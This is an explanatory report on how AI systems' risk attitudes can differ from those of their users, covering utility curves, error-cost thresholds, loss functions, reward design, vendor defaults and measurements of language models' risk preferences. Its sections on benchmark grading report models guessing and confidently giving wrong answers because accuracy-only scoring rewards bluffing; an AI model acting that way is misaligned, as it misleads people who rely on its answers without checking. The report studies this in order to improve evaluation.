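# When an AI system's attitude to risk differs from that of the people who act on its advice

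## What does it mean for an AI system to have a risk attitude?

A risk attitude is the way a chooser trades a higher average result against the spread of possible results, or one kind of error against another. A homeowner shows a risk attitude by paying more for insurance than the average loss it covers, and a doctor does so by ordering a scan when the chance of disease is 2%. AI systems now recommend scans, loans, investments and driving manoeuvres under the same kind of uncertainty, and some act without human approval. Each system makes such trade-offs, whether or not its developers thought about them. A mismatch exists when the system makes them differently from the decision-maker, who acts on its output, or from the affected person, who bears the result.

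Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, describes a medical case. A woman's mammogram showed nothing wrong apart from a small imaging problem, and a needle biopsy was also negative. The image was still slightly fuzzy, however, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. According to Paté-Cornell, the system was risk averse in order to protect patients, and apparently relied on the risk in the general population. The patient was less risk averse and declined the test. She knew her own and her family's medical history, had a second medical opinion, and was concerned about the chance of infection and the pain of recovery.

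Twenty-five years later she was still free of cancer, and Paté-Cornell writes that the decision turned out to be right. But the outcome cannot show that she decided well. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 women in her position had a cancer that surgery would have found. If all 100 declined surgery, 95 would have had no cancer to find, even if they had chosen carelessly, and the other 5 might have reasoned as carefully as she did. Whether she decided well depends on what she knew and wanted at the time.

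### Averages, spread and utility

The usual framework for such a judgement is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing means to one's ends. It starts from a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the chooser values it, and from a probability for each state the world might be in. Multiply each utility by its probability, add up the results, and the total is the option's expected utility:

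EU(A) = Σ p(Sᵢ) × u(A, Sᵢ)

Here the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world and u(A, Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in state Sᵢ. A chooser who follows the theory picks the option with the highest total.

The three risk attitudes are defined over the payoffs themselves, not the utility a chooser assigns to them. When two options have the same average payoff but one has more spread-out payoffs and is therefore riskier, a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between them, a risk-averse chooser prefers the safer one and a risk-seeking chooser prefers the riskier one. *Measuring risk preferences in large language models using adaptive binary search* (Cohen, Littor and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions to AI models and adds the case of unequal averages, where a risk-averse chooser may take the safer option even though the riskier one pays more on average.

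Bets with the same average payoff can carry very different risks. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares three bets. The first is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third is a lottery in which one ball in a million wins 5.5 million and every other ball loses 1. All three average 4.5 (the lottery very nearly so), but hardly anyone would treat them as the same bet.

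An example shows how utility can make the spread of outcomes affect a choice. Someone can have £100 for certain, or a 50% chance of £300 and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages £150, so a risk-neutral chooser takes it. If the chooser's utility is instead the square root of the amount, each further pound adds less than the one before. The sure £100 then has a utility of 10, while the gamble has an expected utility of half the square root of 300, or about 8.66. A certain £75 has the same utility, so the gamble is worth £75 to this chooser, who prefers the sure £100. If utility grows with the square of the amount, the gamble is worth more than its average.

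| Utility of £x | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Choice | −U''(x)/U'(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (risk averse) | £75 | £100 for certain | 1/(2x) |
| x (risk neutral) | £150 | the gamble | 0 |
| x² (risk seeking) | about £212 | the gamble | −1/x |

The last column measures how sharply the utility curve bends. U'(x) is the slope of the curve, the utility that one more pound adds, and U''(x) is the rate at which that slope changes. For a risk-averse chooser, the slope falls as the amount rises, so U'' is negative and the minus sign makes the measure positive. Doubling every utility changes no choice, and dividing by the slope ensures that it doesn't change the measure either. Paté-Cornell defines the risk attitude at a given level x as this ratio. For the square-root chooser, it is 0.005 at £100 and 0.0005 at £1,000. If she owns £100, she would pay about 25p to avoid a coin toss that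 wins or loses her £10. If she owns £1,000, she would pay about 2.5p.

Philosophers disagree about whether a curved utility function captures all of a person's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it does not, and illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. They also both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are sure they can get one at the mediocre one. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the mediocre one. They choose differently despite sharing the same values and beliefs, so on this view risk attitude is a third factor in their choices. A defender of the standard theory can reply that Kate assigns a lower utility to the risky plan because she dislikes the uncertainty.

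That reply is harder to make for a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5m), and the second requires the opposite, so no utility curve over money can produce both. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Clatterbuck and colleagues set out as an alternative, puts extra weight on the worse outcomes. For example, a coin toss that wins 200 or loses 100 averages 50. Buchak's working example squares the chance of doing better than the worst case, which turns 0.5 into 0.25 and values the bet at −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25. If people do choose in this way,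 an AI system that can adjust only the bend of its utility curve cannot match them exactly.

### From error costs to a decision threshold

Many recommendations are a plain yes or no: operate or wait, block the payment or let it through. There are two ways to be wrong. A false alarm (a false positive) means acting when there was no need, at a cost C_FP. A miss (a false negative) means holding back when there was a need, at a cost C_FN. Let p be the probability that the need is real, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

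(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It is 0.50 when the two errors are equally bad, and 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Elkan (2001) derives the rule for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, in a slightly more general form where correct decisions can also carry a loss. The idea appeared earlier in medicine as what Pauker and Kassirer called the treatment threshold, the probability of sickness at which treating and not treating are equally good. *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions* traces later work back to them.

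*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes a case in which a false alarm has a cost of 20 and a miss has a cost of 80. If the probability of the event is 0.30, acting has an expected cost of 0.70 × 20 = 14 and holding back has an expected cost of 0.30 × 80 = 24. Acting is therefore right, even though the event will probably not happen. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. The probability above which acting is right depends only on the ratio of the costs, so it is 0.20 for costs of 20 and 80 and also for costs of 1 and 4. The costs need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

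A classifier's decision threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if the developer never considered the question. Standard learning methods aim for the highest accuracy, and as Elkan points out, the resulting classifiers implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, has the same default, which its developers call "most likely not optimal for the task at hand" in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*.

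The formula also shows when a mismatch changes the advice. If a system acts above 0.10 and its user would act only above 0.50, the two agree on cases at 0.05 and 0.80 and disagree only on cases between 0.10 and 0.50. In yes-or-no decisions, the effect of a mismatch therefore depends largely on how many cases fall between the two thresholds, so Paté-Cornell's claim that differences in risk attitude prevent relevant advice is too strong for such decisions.

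### Two meanings of one term

A curved utility describes how much a chooser dislikes spread in the amount of some good, such as money, whereas an error-cost ratio compares two kinds of harm, such as a missed tumour and an unnecessary operation. A chooser who follows the threshold rule minimises average cost and is therefore risk neutral about cost, even with a threshold of 0.01, which people would ordinarily call very cautious.

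When errors cost money, the shape of the utility curve and the relative size of the losses can both affect the decision threshold. Suppose someone with £100 would lose £10 from a false alarm and £90 from a miss. If their utility is linear, they should raise the alarm when the probability of the event exceeds 0.10. With square-root utility, losing £10 lowers utility by 0.51 units and losing £90 lowers it by 6.84, so the threshold drops to about 0.07. An observer who sees only the 0.07 threshold can't tell whether the person has square-root utility and faces these losses, or has linear utility and considers a miss about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

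Researchers use "risk attitude" for both of these. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, have models choose between investments with stated average returns and standard deviations (a measure of spread), and estimate a single number for how much return a model gives up to avoid spread, which fits the curved-utility sense. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, ask a model how dangerous a situation looks and then what it would do, using tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Their "risk attitude" is the step from perceived danger to action, which is closer to a threshold. A model could be timid on one measure and bold on the other without contradiction. In this report, "risk attitude" covers both senses, with "curved utility" or "error-cost ratio" added where the difference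 matters.

### Preferences and beliefs

A system can also give unwelcome advice because it has the probability wrong, which is a separate problem from its attitude to risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Bundorf and Polyakova, 2022) explains that in the standard economic model, a choice under uncertainty requires both the likelihood of each outcome and its utility. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two clinicians who agree on the probability of an emergency but recommend different things because they differ on how bad it is to miss an emergency compared with raising a false alarm.

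A system's probabilities can be tested against events. They are calibrated if, among the cases it puts at 30%, the event happens about 30% of the time. There is no equivalent test for how heavily the system should weigh one kind of error against another. Yamin and colleagues argue that no utility function is correct for everyone, since a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. Paté-Cornell likewise holds that there is no "right" risk attitude. Because estimating probabilities and weighing errors are separate tasks, a model that fails to recognise emergencies needs better diagnostic ability, while one that recognises them but weighs the errors badly needs different priorities.

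From outside, a fault in a system's probabilities can look the same as a fault in how it weighs errors. A system that recommends action may have put the probability at 0.30 and treated a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, or put it at 0.60 and treated the two errors as equally bad. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore ask a model for its probability separately before they infer from its decisions how heavily it weighs each kind of error. Poor calibration can also mislead an observer. Suppose a system puts 0.20 on events that happen one time in ten, and recommends action once its probability reaches 0.20. Its recommendations match those of a well-calibrated system with a threshold of 0.10, so it looks as if it treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, although its actual ratio is four.

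The patient who declined surgery differed from the system in both beliefs and preferences. Her family and medical history gave her reason to think cancer less likely than the general figures suggested. She also disliked surgery and was willing to live with a remote chance of a late diagnosis, and only these preferences make a mismatch in risk attitude. Even if she and the system agreed on the earlier 5% chance of cancer, they could disagree about surgery. If the system treats a missed cancer as 30 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, its threshold is 1/31, about 3%, so it recommends surgery. If she puts the ratio at 10, her threshold is 1/11, about 9%, so she declines.

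### Systems with and without a utility function

If the system had reported only "5%", she would have done the weighing herself. Paté-Cornell (2023), in *Two different aspects of biases in the use of AI*, makes this distinction between AI that manages information and AI that suggests or makes decisions. Information is never entirely free of values, because someone chose the data, but it tends to be more neutral about risk. An automatic decision reflects a risk attitude, and the managers, commanders and doctors who receive the decision do not always know what that attitude is. Paté-Cornell developed this concern in "Preferences in AI algorithms" (*Risk Analysis*, 2024). Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, highlight two questions it raises: how to identify the risk attitude a tool implies, and how to communicate the results and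 perhaps modify them before they are used in a risk analysis.

The 2025 article gives several reasons why a system may have the wrong risk attitude. The analyst who builds it may not know who will use it. It may have to advise a group whose members have different utilities, so no single setting suits them all. Or its recommendations may be based on what crowds of people chose in the past, in a different environment. Even a system that matches its user's risk attitude at first may not match it later. In another of Paté-Cornell's cases, a skipper can specify a risk attitude before a sailing race but may want a different one midway, when competitors do something unexpected.

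Paté-Cornell assumes that the algorithm obeys von Neumann's axioms, the consistency conditions from which expected utility follows, and that analysts have written into it a utility function over outcomes measured in a single unit, such as dollars. An analyst can then easily describe a mismatch by comparing −U''(x)/U'(x) in the program with the same quantity for the user, and can in principle correct it by adjusting the program. Most systems that learn from data have no such function. A neural network consists of a very large number of numerical weights, and no single weight represents how bad a missed cancer is. Any risk attitude the network has comes from its training, including the loss function that scored its errors.

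Such a system still has an implied risk attitude, the one that best explains what it recommends. As Yamin and colleagues observe, a model that sorts patients without being told how to weigh the two errors necessarily applies some trade-off between them. Researchers have to infer the risk attitude. Buchanan and Foster show that the scores a language model computes for its possible next words play the same mathematical role as utilities in an economist's model of choice. Researchers can read those scores directly in models with public weights and estimate them from repeated choices in closed models. To get a figure for risk aversion, they must still assume a particular form of utility function and fit it to the scores.

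An implied risk attitude is a description of a system's behaviour, and it is only as good as its fit to the system's choices. The system need not contain anything that resembles caution or boldness, although Sun and colleagues even write of risk "personalities". But its choices must be regular enough for one curve or ratio to account for most of them. If they change with the order of the options or the wording of the question, the system may have no single attitude to compare with the user's.

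## How do training and design build in a risk attitude?

Developers can set a system's attitude to risk without discussing risk. They pick a loss function, a reward, a marking scheme or a default setting, often for convenience, and that choice determines which errors the system avoids and which it tolerates. The effect is clearest in a model that forecasts a single number.

### Forecasts of a single number

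Suppose a train's last five delays were 10, 10, 10, 20 and 100 minutes, and a model must forecast the next delay from these alone. The best forecast is the mean, 30 minutes, if training scores it by squared error, but the median, 10 minutes, if training uses absolute error. Raising a forecast by one minute adds a minute of absolute error for every delay at or below it and removes a minute for every delay above it, so the total is lowest at the median. Under squared error, one miss of 70 minutes counts as much as 49 misses of 10 minutes, so the 100-minute delay pulls the forecast up.

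Quantile loss, or "pinball" loss, lets a developer set the balance with a number α between 0 and 1. For a forecast x and an actual delay y, the loss is

α × (y − x) if the delay is longer than the forecast,

(1 − α) × (x − y) if it is shorter.

At α = 0.9, the penalty for each minute of underestimate is nine times the penalty for each minute of overestimate. The best forecast is then the 0.9 quantile, the shortest time that at least 90% of delays don't exceed, which here is 100 minutes. In general, α is the penalty for a minute's underestimate divided by the sum of the two penalties, the same kind of ratio that gives a decision threshold. A passenger with a flight to catch may want the forecast for α = 0.9, while someone meeting a friend for coffee may be happy with the median.

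| Loss function | Best forecast for the five delays | Errors it penalises most |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 30 minutes | large misses in either direction |
| Absolute error | 10 minutes | neither direction more than the other |
| Pinball loss, α = 0.9 | 100 minutes | underestimates |
| Absolute percentage error (the miss divided by the actual delay) | 10 minutes | misses when the delay is short |
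| Relative error (the miss divided by the forecast) | 100 minutes | misses when the forecast is low |

The choice of loss function can make an ignorant forecaster score better than a knowledgeable one. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician (0.96 against 0.97) and a much lower absolute percentage error, and the optimist had the lowest relative error.

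The statistician could have beaten both rivals by tailoring her forecast to the loss. With the same knowledge, she should report 0.455 times the mean under absolute error and 2.366 times the mean under relative error, about five times as much. Under absolute percentage error, she should report a number as close to zero as possible. Businesses often use this last measure; in three of the four surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents did. It gives extra weight to small outcomes, so a company that trains a demand forecast on it will tend to order too little stock, even if nobody there decided that running out was better than having stock left over.

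Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it with "some" function is not meaningful. The forecaster must either know the loss function in advance or be asked for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile. The user needs the same information, because a forecast of a 10-minute delay could be cautious for a punctual train or bold for one that is sometimes 100 minutes late.

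### Classifiers and class weights

A classifier's ordinary training contains no such preference between errors. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If the true chance of disease is q and the model reports p, the expected loss is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = q. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper, and Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, point out that most standard losses have it. The model does best by reporting the true probability, whatever anyone thinks of misses and false alarms. The preference enters afterwards, with the default cut-off of 0.5 or whatever the developer puts in its place.

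Developers who want more caution often build it into training instead. They multiply the loss on positive cases by a weight w, so that the expected loss becomes −wq log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). The lowest point moves to

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 9, a true probability of 0.10 becomes a reported 0.9/(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.50. If the developer keeps the cut-off at 0.5, the system acts whenever the true probability exceeds 0.10, which is the right threshold for someone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. But the reported number is no longer a probability. Autor and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector trained with a penalty for misses 99 times as large as the penalty for false alarms. Under the formula, a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia would get a score of 84%. A doctor who reads that score as a probability will think the patient is probably ill, but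 the score is high mostly because the developer gave misses so much weight.

Engineers also use weights for a reason unrelated to how bad each kind of error is. When one class is rare, weights keep the common class from dominating training. If 1% of the cases in a yes-or-no task are positive, giving the two classes equal total weight requires w = 99. With the cut-off still at 0.5, the classifier then acts on any probability above 1%, just as if its developer had judged a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Including each rare case 99 times in the training data has the same effect. The two motives can be hard to separate in practice. Autor and colleagues note that either or both could justify the ratio of 99 to 1 in their experiments, and they also find that weighting can make a model learn less well.

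### Rewards, averages and worst cases

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. The standard aim is the highest average total reward, so an agent that achieves it is risk neutral in reward. Thoma observes in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the standard approach to designing artificial agents implies that they pursue their goals in this risk-neutral way, whereas people are often risk averse.

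An agent that is risk neutral in reward need not be risk neutral in money or time, because the designer decides how reward depends on them. For example, an agent whose reward is the square root of the money it wins will choose like the square-root chooser in the previous section. A designer who knows the user's utility curve can therefore use it as the reward function.

Designers can also build in a risk attitude by accident. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for arriving within 15 minutes and 0 otherwise. One route always takes 16 minutes, and another takes 10 or 60 minutes with equal probability. The robot will learn to take the second route, even though it averages 35 minutes, because the first never earns anything. If roadworks end and the first route drops to 14 minutes, the robot will learn to take that one instead. A pass-or-fail reward thus makes a system seek risk when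 the safe option misses the target and avoid risk when the safe option meets it.

Penalties for accidents work like error-cost ratios. If a self-driving car earns 1 for each minute it saves and loses 10,000 for a collision, it should accept a manoeuvre that saves two minutes and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a collision, since the reward is 2 and the expected penalty is 1. With a penalty of 30,000, the expected penalty is 3 and the car should refuse. Training finds the best behaviour for a given penalty, but someone has to set the penalty.

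A designer can instead leave the reward alone and change what the agent is trained to maximise. One option is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 20%. Suppose the train from the earlier example has a one-in-five chance of each of its five delays, while a bus is always 40 minutes late. The train's average delay is 30 minutes, so an agent that minimises the average takes the train. In the worst fifth of cases, the train is 100 minutes late, so an agent that minimises the average delay in those cases takes the bus. Widening the share makes the agent less cautious, and it switches to the train once the share passes two-thirds. At 100%, the measure is the ordinary average.

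This kind of caution has drawbacks. An agent that looks only at the worst fifth gains nothing if the railway eliminates all three 10-minute delays, because its score depends entirely on the 100-minute one. An agent that attends only to the worst 1% can learn directly from just one trial in a hundred. Training a forecaster is also harder. A developer can get it to report a mean or a quantile by choosing the right loss function, but that alone doesn't work for conditional value at risk. Gneiting proves that, for any reasonably broad set of probability distributions, no loss function makes the true conditional value at risk the uniquely best forecast.

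### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models begin their training much as classifiers do. They learn to predict the next word under a logarithmic loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated at that stage and less so after reinforcement learning. Developers then judge later versions by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

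In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model that guesses when unsure to a student who bluffs in an exam. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most benchmarks award one mark for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing, however unsure it is. A random guess at a birthday, for example, has a 1-in-365 chance of being right and so earns an average of 1/365 of a mark.

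A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses k marks and the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. That beats the zero for abstaining when

p > k / (1 + k).

The cut-off for answering is 0.50 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.90 for a penalty of 9. This is the threshold rule for yes-or-no decisions, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a withheld correct answer as the miss. Right-or-wrong grading sets the penalty, k, to zero and so treats a wrong answer as no worse than silence, although most people who ask about a drug dose would consider it worse.

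Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a passable answer containing invented facts. Benchmarks mostly measure models rather than train them directly, so they have to influence behaviour through developers. The researchers argue that developers choose data, model designs and training methods with these scores in mind.

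In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy for hallucination. They gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The remedy was to have each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged that its two answers disagreed.

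| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Score with a penalty of 1 | Same score with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The remedy reduced errors in all four models, but it also made them withhold some correct answers. In every case, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy, and one who deducted a mark for each error would adopt it. The experiment shows that judging by accuracy alone gives developers an incentive to reject a good remedy, but not how often a laboratory has done so for that reason.

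The researchers also tried stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but a low score could equally come from a model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and gave too little weight to the penalty.

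### What graders and laboratories have changed

Some graders now deduct marks for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its probability of being right is above 0.50. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions left unanswered.

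In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and that the most accurate models tended to guess. By the start of November 2026, the lowest rate had fallen to 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the fall is still large and shows that a leading model can decline to answer nearly everything it would get wrong. It is harder to say whether penalties in benchmarks caused the change, since laboratories had other reasons to reduce false answers.

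Heavy guessing also persists. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the same standings, 68%, and a net score of 46. The gap means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Someone who wants an answer to as many questions as possible might prefer it to Gemini 4 Argon, but someone who will act on each answer without checking might not.

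The overall rankings combine tests that penalize errors differently. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the weight in the company's general index of model ability to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Consider a model that gets half of the questions right and a quarter wrong, and leaves a quarter unanswered. Answering one more question raises its expected combined score on these two parts only if its chance of being right is above about two-thirds. Another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions graded as right or wrong, so any guess is worth making.

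A legal benchmark in the company's collection goes further and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. That gives an agent a strong reason to leave a doubtful claim out of a good memo. But the lowest possible mark is still zero, so an agent with nothing reliable to submit loses nothing by bluffing.

In *Why language models hallucinate*, a post on its website, OpenAI acknowledges that accuracy-only scoreboards encourage developers to build models that guess, and recommends penalising confident errors more heavily than uncertainty. Its guidance for its own models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini abstained often and made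 far fewer errors, though its accuracy was slightly lower.

Any fixed penalty for wrong answers still builds in a risk attitude. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up weight limit for a lift. A penalty of 1 may be too high for the acronym and is certainly too low for the lift. An open rubric lets a test cover a range of stakes, but users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, as the researchers concede.

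### Learning from people

Imitation learning, which trains a model on records of what experts did, may not give the model their attitude to risk, so it may not remove the need to choose these numbers. Muni, Derman and colleagues, in *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, find that standard methods cannot reproduce some of the policies that are optimal for a risk-sensitive expert. These methods assume that experts maximise their average return and that each choice depends only on the current situation, but behavioural economists have found that people are sensitive to risk and take past experience into account.

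A program that assumes people judge risks only by their average outcome can misjudge what they value. Suppose a homeowner pays £300 a year to insure a £200,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of destruction, although the average loss is only £200. She pays the extra £100 because she dislikes risk, but a program that assumes she is risk neutral would infer that losing the house would cost her at least £300,000. If it later acted on her behalf, it might spend £250,000 to prevent a fire that was certain to destroy the house, when she could have replaced the house for £200,000.

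The assumption about the current situation fails when an expert's willingness to gamble depends on how things have gone so far. Suppose a courier must deliver within 60 minutes. At a junction she can take a main road that needs 30 minutes, or a shortcut that needs 10 or 50 with equal probability. If she has used 20 minutes, she takes the main road and arrives on time. If she has used 40, the main road would make her late, so she tries the shortcut. If the two situations are equally common, a model that copies her choices at the junction without data on the time used will choose between the routes at random, taking each half the time. She makes 75% of deliveries on time, while the model makes 50%. Adding the elapsed time to the data would fix the problem here, but records of expert decisions often leave out the history that mattered.

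A model that learns from many people also has the problem that they disagree. If 70 of 100 doctors would order a scan for a certain patient, a model that reproduces this split orders the scan for 70% of such patients, even though each doctor might have treated all of them the same way. If the model always picks the most common choice, it orders the scan for all of them, and its decisions don't reflect the attitude of the other 30 doctors.

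Developers also train language models on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers tune the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which draws on earlier research, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns this preference. Raters usually lose nothing if the confident answer they pick is wrong, but someone who later relies on a similar answer may lose a lot. Experiments on how this tuning affects risk attitudes have had mixed results, which the next section describes.

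### Defaults set by the vendor

Finally, someone has to decide how the product behaves by default. Autor and colleagues describe an engineer who builds a system to advise on chest X-rays. She could build in the preferences of the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the software company that employs her.

The same error may affect these parties very differently. Suppose a patient considers a missed pneumonia ten times as bad as unnecessary treatment. She should then be treated if her probability of pneumonia is above about 9%. If the company expects to pay damages for missed cases and nothing for unnecessary treatment, it may prefer to treat a miss as 100 times as bad, which lowers the threshold to about 1%. A system that uses the company's threshold will recommend treatment to patients whose probability is between 1% and 9%, even if they weigh the two errors as she does and would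 be better off without it.

Thoma mentions that German law makes individual users liable for damage involving parking sensors. A manufacturer that pays for neither false alarms nor missed obstacles has a commercial reason to avoid false alarms, which annoy customers. Drivers hear every false beep but seldom learn of a near miss. These arguments concern only incentives, and vendors may also be conscientious or may leave a software library's default setting in place.

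Even a vendor that cared only about its customers' interests would struggle to find one good setting. Thoma considers designers who give users no control but do their best to estimate what those users value. If one user considers a miss as bad as a false alarm and another considers it 19 times as bad, the system should raise an alarm at a probability of 0.50 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Averaging these thresholds gives 0.275, while averaging the ratios of 1 and 19 gives 10, which implies a threshold of about 0.09. The "average user" therefore depends on what the vendor averages, and neither threshold suits either user.

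Customers who adjust a default can make matters worse if they don't know what risk attitude the system already has. Suppose a vendor trains a detector with a weight of 9 on positive cases and leaves the cut-off at 0.5, so that it flags cases above a true probability of 0.10. A hospital that also considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm takes the scores for ordinary probabilities and lowers the cut-off to 0.10. The detector now flags cases above a true probability of about 1.2%, as if a miss were 81 times as bad.

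## What risk attitudes do current language models show?

Three large studies have estimated the risk attitudes of language models released between 2023 and the first half of 2026. Many of the models tended to be cautious, though to very different degrees. It is less clear whether the results reflect the models themselves or mainly how the researchers questioned them.

### Twelve models choose between portfolios

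Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models that were publicly available in June 2026. Seven had public weights and came from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The other five were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main experiment, all twelve answered without reasoning first. Each question described two investment portfolios by average return and standard deviation, asked for A or B, and ended with the words "I choose Option", so that the model's next word was its choice.

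At the setting the researchers used, the odds of A over B depend only on the gap between the model's next-word scores for the two letters:

P(A) / P(B) = e^(s_A − s_B)

Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. The gap therefore shows how strongly the model favours one portfolio. Buchanan and Foster assume that the gap is proportional to the difference in the portfolios' value, which they define as

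V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the average return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. β is zero for a risk-neutral model and positive for a risk-averse one. For the open models, the researchers found β by fitting this formula to the score gaps for up to 680 pairs of portfolios. For the closed models, they asked about each of 400 pairs 20 times in each order and looked for the β that best explained how often the model chose A.

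All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. GPT-4o was at 0.007, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.005 and the other three closed models at 0.004. By the formula, a portfolio with a standard deviation of 25% is as attractive as one with an average return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15% if it returns about 7.3% for Qwen3 8B, or about 11.7% for Ministral. At a return of 9%, the formula therefore ranks the riskier portfolio higher for Qwen and lower for Ministral.

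The models also differed in how consistently they acted on these preferences. When one portfolio had an advantage worth one percentage point of return, Gemma 4 31B chose it with odds of about 4.4 to 1, but Llama 3.1 8B did so with odds of only 1.04 to 1. So Llama has a measurable attitude to risk on average, but in any single answer it may well pick the portfolio it values less.

The models did well on basic consistency. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, every model gave it the higher probability. A model that preferred A to B and B to C nearly always preferred A to C. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 86%.

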